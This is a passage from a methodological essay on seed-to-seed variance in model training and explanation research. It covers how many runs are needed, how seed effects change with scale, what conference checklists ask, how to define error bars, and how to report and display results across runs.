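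The three runs differed by up to 7.7 points, about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points from the choice of questions. It is fairer to compare standard deviations, which were 4.4 points for training and 1.7 for sampling, a ratio of about 2.5. Three runs give a poor estimate of the training standard deviation, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points, but even the lower end is above the standard deviation for sampling.

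The extra runs overturned five conclusions that the team had already written down. It had attributed differences of up to 6.3 points to the data or the recipe, but all of them were smaller than the gap between two seeds. The team then used the 7.7-point range as its noise level, which is still too low a threshold for comparing single runs. If the standard deviation really is 4.4 points, two runs have to differ by 1.96 × √2 × 4.4, or about 12 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a true effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds for each recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than the team could run.

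One accuracy effect held up, with good but not conclusive evidence, because the team could pool 15 runs from the whole project. Six Qwen models trained only on examples with written reasoning averaged 73.6, while nine that also went through a second phase with ordinary instructions averaged 66.7. The model from the first group scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings (P(A > B) = 0.96), and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008. However, the runs used different versions of the training data. Comparing only runs with the same version gave p = 0.125, but this left so few combinations that p could not have gone below 0.0625.

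Other properties barely changed with the seed. All three retrained models reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning length was 132, 148 and 152 words. None of 1,000 reasoning texts was in Greek before fine-tuning, and about 98 per cent were afterwards. Seed noise could not plausibly explain that difference, so one run would have been enough to detect it. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3 to 41 per cent across the same three seeds, so a team needs to estimate the noise separately for each measure.

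### The case for single runs

People use one particular trained model, and an average over runs that nobody deployed may not describe it. This is a good reason to audit the deployed model itself, and averages over seeds can even hinder that audit. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), which presents a tool for finding relevant passages in past conversations, reports an average ranking score of 0.6560 over five seeds. The developers did not save those five models, and the one they published comes from a later run. They warn that 0.6560 is an estimate for the method and not the score of the published model. A user who wants to know how well the published model works has to score it. This does not justify using that model's score to recommend the method to someone who will train a new one.

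Cost is the usual reason for training large models only once, but it doesn't make a single run more informative. A reasonable compromise is to repeat only the comparison on which the conclusion depends most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) does this in examining whether language models benefit from a short initial phase of training on artificial data. It uses single runs for most configurations, but for the most important one, with 3 billion parameters, it adds runs with two more seeds, both with and without the initial phase.

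These runs also support the argument that large effects survive retraining. The method's large gains on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, two tests of predicting how a text continues, appeared with all three seeds. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, while the models without the initial phase differed by up to 1.6 points. A single run would have correctly shown the large effects, but its grammar result would have been arbitrary. The researchers still needed the repeated runs, or a good variance estimate borrowed from elsewhere, to know which effects were large compared with the noise.

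### Do seed effects shrink with scale?

If larger models varied less between seeds, single runs would be more trustworthy for the models that are hardest to retrain. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* provides the best evidence that they do. It compares the next-word probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every word the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more.

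Early in training, all the models learned how common each word is, which made their predictions similar. They then diverged as they began to use context, although every model was still improving. After about step 2,000 they slowly converged again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended training about as different from each other as they had started.

Even the larger models converged unevenly. Their predictions agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the models differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Rare and specific words often reveal the topic of a text, so feature attributions may depend most on the words where models still disagree. The study didn't test this. Its largest model also has only 410 million parameters, the one size at which van der Wal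 and colleagues found outlier runs.

Results from larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with eight seeds on 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable, as it was in the 3-billion-parameter experiment. Stability may therefore depend on the benchmark as much as on the model's size.

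The two studies of initial training on artificial data also disagree. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* found that the main gains were stable at 3 billion parameters, and suggested that large training batches may help by making each update less noisy. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated each setup three times in several languages and found high variance in its smallest models (154 million parameters) and its larger ones. Some setups made training more efficient in one run and less efficient in another. The studies used different languages and measures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of model size.

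Fine-tuning can be noisy even when the pretrained model is large, as the 7.7-point range for the 36-billion-parameter Qwen model shows. That model activates only a small part of its network for each token, and the researchers don't know whether this design increases the noise. None of these studies measured explanations. A team that uses the between-run variance of a small model therefore can't assume that it is an upper limit for a larger one, and should repeat at least a few runs at the largest size it can train.

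## What should a report of the results contain?

Machine learning papers report variation more often than they used to, at least in some fields. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, examined papers on graph learning, which trains models on networks such as molecules or citation links. The share of papers with standard deviations for more than 30 per cent of their results rose from 36.4 per cent in 2017 to roughly 80 per cent in 2022, and has stayed there. Ritzert notes that the number of runs behind these standard deviations is often hidden in an appendix, and his analysis assumes four runs when the number is unavailable.

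There seems to be no similar count for research on explanations, and the counts for other fields are older or smaller. For *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), Bethard read 85 articles on language processing from 2015 to 2021 that contained the phrase "random seed". In 24 of them, the researchers used a single fixed seed. Another 24 compared models by varying only the seed, which Bethard also considers risky because the seed is a small part of what could vary. His search missed articles that never mention a seed, so single runs were probably more common than his figures suggest. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) found that none of the four related studies it cites showed results from several runs.

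Papers that repeat their training may still report little about how the results varied. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) reviews research on the effects of randomness. Most of the papers it covers reduced their runs to summary values, some left out the standard deviation, and only a few looked at the whole distribution.

### What conference checklists ask

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors in a checklist about error bars but accepts "no" with a good reason, such as the cost of computing. The 2021 question used variation across random seeds as its example. The 2023 version also allowed other information about statistical significance. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) objects to the expanded statistical requirements but thinks the original question was reasonable, because knowing whether a result is stable is useful.

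*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces the newer guidance, which would suit a study of explanations well. Authors should state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) also includes the number of runs behind each result.

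Under the checklist of ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for language-processing conferences, authors must make clear whether a number is a maximum, a mean or the result of a single run. The checklist is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the conferences now publish the answers with each accepted paper.

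A completed checklist can omit important details. In its answer about error bars, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) mentions ten repetitions and a mean, but no measure of spread. The answer in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions averages over three seeds and the best result across them, without error bars. Two papers on sparse autoencoders do better. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives means and standard deviations over three seeds, although its answer doesn't name the step that the seeds control. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals and results across seeds, and explains both in appendices.

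### The items to report

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Which seeds varied, and what stayed fixed | The measured spread covers only what varied |
| The number of runs and the number of instances | Extra instances cannot replace extra runs |
| Every run's score | Readers can spot unusual runs and recalculate the statistics |
| What each error bar is, and what it covers | The same "±" can stand for very different amounts of variation |
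| The accuracy of every run | Readers can judge whether the models are equivalent |
| How the authors chose any run they display | The best run makes a method look better than it usually is |
| Failed runs, and any runs left out | Without them, the claim covers only successful runs |

### Naming the seed

The term "seed variance" can refer to variation in the choice of prompts rather than to variation between training runs. Mechanistic Validity's *F02 — Seed Variance*, a web page that names no author or publisher, uses it this way. Its procedure scores one circuit (a group of model components thought to perform a task) on 20 random subsets of prompts and divides the standard deviation of the scores by their mean. The page describes single-seed results as trustworthy if this ratio is below 0.02.

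The fine-tuned classifier from earlier sections would pass this test. The ratio would be about 0.016 across random subsets of 400 articles (0.01 divided by the mean score of 0.62), but it was 0.044 across training runs (0.027 divided by 0.62).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, proposes a measure called cross-seed agreement, which is the average similarity between the features or mechanisms a method finds under each pair of seeds. The definition covers both training a method and merely applying it, so a paper that reports the measure has to say which of the two it repeated.

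A sentence or two is usually enough to state what differed between runs. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests for leaked benchmark questions, lists every run with its training seed and states that nothing else changed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) defines a MultiBERTs run as one pretraining seed with one fixed fine-tuning seed. It also checks the effect of fixing the fine-tuning seed. On all three tasks, the variance was within 20 per cent of the variance in the full collection, which has five fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining seed.

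### What the error bar means

Suppose a paper reports a score of "0.62 ± 0.03" from five runs. Without a definition, the number after the sign has at least three plausible meanings:

| What 0.03 stands for | Standard deviation between runs | 95 per cent interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.030 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Standard error | 0.067 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Half the width of a 95 per cent interval | 0.024 | 0.59 to 0.65 |

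An error bar might also show only the variation between instances for one trained model. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studies how evenly speech models serve different groups of speakers, finds this problem in published work, including its authors' own. The intervals came from resampling the test data for released models, so they left out the variance from training.

Even when a report names its measure of spread, the name can be wrong. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks and reported the "variance" of its accuracy. Their formula contains a square root, so the reported values are standard deviations. On one version of RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the mean accuracy was 69.6 per cent and the "variance" was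 18.22. A reader who took the label literally would infer a standard deviation of 4.3 points instead of 18.22.

### Every run, including the failures

The same result shows why a mean and a standard deviation are not enough. On another version of RTE, the mean accuracy was 84.0 per cent. If three runs reached 84 per cent and two failed at 48 per cent, which is about chance for RTE's two classes, the mean would be 69.6 and the standard deviation 17.6. Failed runs may therefore explain the large spread. A list of the five accuracies would show whether any runs failed and whether it made sense to average the explanations from all five.

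Models with similar accuracy can make different predictions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of the five models had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but a pair of models disagreed on about 5 per cent of the questions on average. Papers that compare explanations between runs should report how often the models disagree, as well as their accuracy, because explanations of different answers are expected to differ.

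Individual scores also let readers check a paper's statistics. *Nanopath* (2026), on models for analysing tissue images, lists the scores of two training recipes, each with three seeds, and states that the data splits and the randomness in scoring stayed fixed. It treats a gain of 0.004 as reliable. The listed scores have a pooled standard deviation of 0.00168. Multiplying this by 3.93, the factor Chanin used for SAE scores, gives a threshold of 0.0066 for comparing two single runs, so the paper's threshold is probably too low for that comparison.

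With very few runs, the list may be more informative than a significance test. *Phantom Gains* reports the spread across its three seeds instead of a pooled p-value, because three seeds are too few to justify pooling.

### How the displayed run was chosen

Picking the run with the best validation score is a legitimate way to choose a model, and Bethard counts it among the safe uses of seeds. But its score is a poor estimate of what the training method usually produces. If run averages have a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of ten will on average be about 0.046 above the mean. Comparing the best run of one method with a typical run of another could make two equally good methods appear to differ by that much.

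*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how to check whether a displayed result is typical. As a control, it switched off randomly chosen attention heads (components of a language model) and reported the effect for one seed. It then ran eight more seeds and found where the original result ranked among them. For the model OLMo 1B, the original result was at the median. For Pythia 1B, the effect was large enough that one seed was inadequate. These seeds control the choice of heads, not the training, but a paper could report where a displayed training run ranks in the same way.

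### A bad results line and a better one

Imagine that a team fine-tunes a classifier with methods A and B, using five seeds for each. It then writes:

> Method A gives more faithful explanations than method B (0.66 ± 0.01 against 0.60 ± 0.01, p < 0.01).

The numbers come from one seed, and "±" is the standard error over 200 articles. Here are all the results:

| Training seed | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Score, A | Score, B | Difference |
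|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 95.2% | 95.7% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 95.9% | 95.5% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 95.4% | 95.1% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 95.7% | 95.6% | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

The team had picked seed 4, which gave method A its highest score and its largest advantage. A better version would be:

> We fine-tuned the same pretrained model five times with each method. Training seeds 1 to 5 controlled the data order, dropout and initial classification head, while the data split and hyperparameters stayed fixed. On the same 200 test articles, mean comprehensiveness was 0.62 for method A and 0.58 for method B. The mean difference between methods with the same seed was 0.04 (standard deviation across seeds 0.016; 95% t interval 0.02 to 0.06, for these articles). All ten runs finished, and the table gives their scores and accuracies.

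Method A is still ahead, but by less, and the interval now supports a claim about the methods. The paired differences matter here because a reader with only the two means and standard deviations would have to treat the runs as independent, and would get an interval of about 0.00 to 0.08.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, report paired results of this kind. Their tool is meant to put a language model's internal activation into words by reconstructing the text that produced it. Another model answers questions about the original text from the reconstruction alone, and a judge model scores the answers from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues train the tool to reconstruct texts, then train it further to prefer reconstructions that score well.

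To test the second stage, they trained the tool with five seeds and calculated the gain within each seed. Scores rose by an average of 0.089 on questions about the overall meaning (paired standard deviation 0.010) and 0.070 on questions about details (paired standard deviation 0.009). With five runs, the 95 per cent intervals are about 0.077 to 0.101 and 0.059 to 0.081, so the gains are well established for this setup. The language model being explained stayed the same, so the result applies only to retraining the explanation tool.

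The paper's main result, the comparison with other tools, uses only seed 42. The best version for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.624 overall, compared with 0.492 for the strongest competitor. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the five-seed test used a different model and only one round of the second stage, so its standard deviation doesn't directly apply here. The gap between two versions of the tool in the same comparison is only 0.016 (0.624 against 0.608) and should be interpreted more cautiously. If single scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, two of them would have to differ by about 0.028 for the difference to be significant.

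### Wording a single-run result

For classifiers A and B in the previous section, a correct statement would be:

> Model A's explanations scored 0.05 higher than model B's on the same 400 articles (95% interval over articles: 0.026 to 0.074). Each model comes from a single training run, so this result does not show which training method gives more faithful explanations.

*What Broke & Why* likewise recommends presenting single-seed results as measurements with stated bounds, not as gains from training. It also argues that variation within one trial can show that variation between seeds must be small. In its example, a measurement changed by only 1.6 percentage points across different settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. But differences between training runs could shift the measurement by the same amount at every temperature.

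### One explanation, an average or a distribution

Papers usually illustrate their scores with sample explanations. If the claim is about one deployed model, the samples should come from that model. It is harder to choose which model to take samples from when the claim is about a training method.

Suppose ten equally accurate classifiers label the earlier film review, which contains "superb" and "moving", as positive. In six of them, "superb" has an attribution of 0.8 and "moving" has 0.1, while in the other four these values are reversed. A single explanation would show only one of these patterns. The average, 0.52 for "superb" and 0.38 for "moving", would match none of the ten models.

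Box plots for each word, which the UCLouvain group uses, would show that both attributions range from 0.1 to 0.8, but not that each model relies on one word or the other. The same plots would result if four models relied on both words, two on "superb" alone and four on neither. A few complete explanations from actual runs, with the number of runs that resemble each, would show this pattern. This works when the explanations form distinct groups. If they vary gradually, as in Bensmail's logistic regressions, it is better to show one from the middle and some from the extremes, and to state how they were chosen.

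Loncour and colleagues point out that a distribution gives readers more to process than a single explanation, and they leave open how this affects plausibility. There is little evidence on how much readers can handle. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 with any human evaluation. Until there is more evidence, a reasonable compromise is to show one real explanation in the main text, add a sentence such as "'superb' ranked first in six of ten equally accurate models", and put the full distribution in an appendix.
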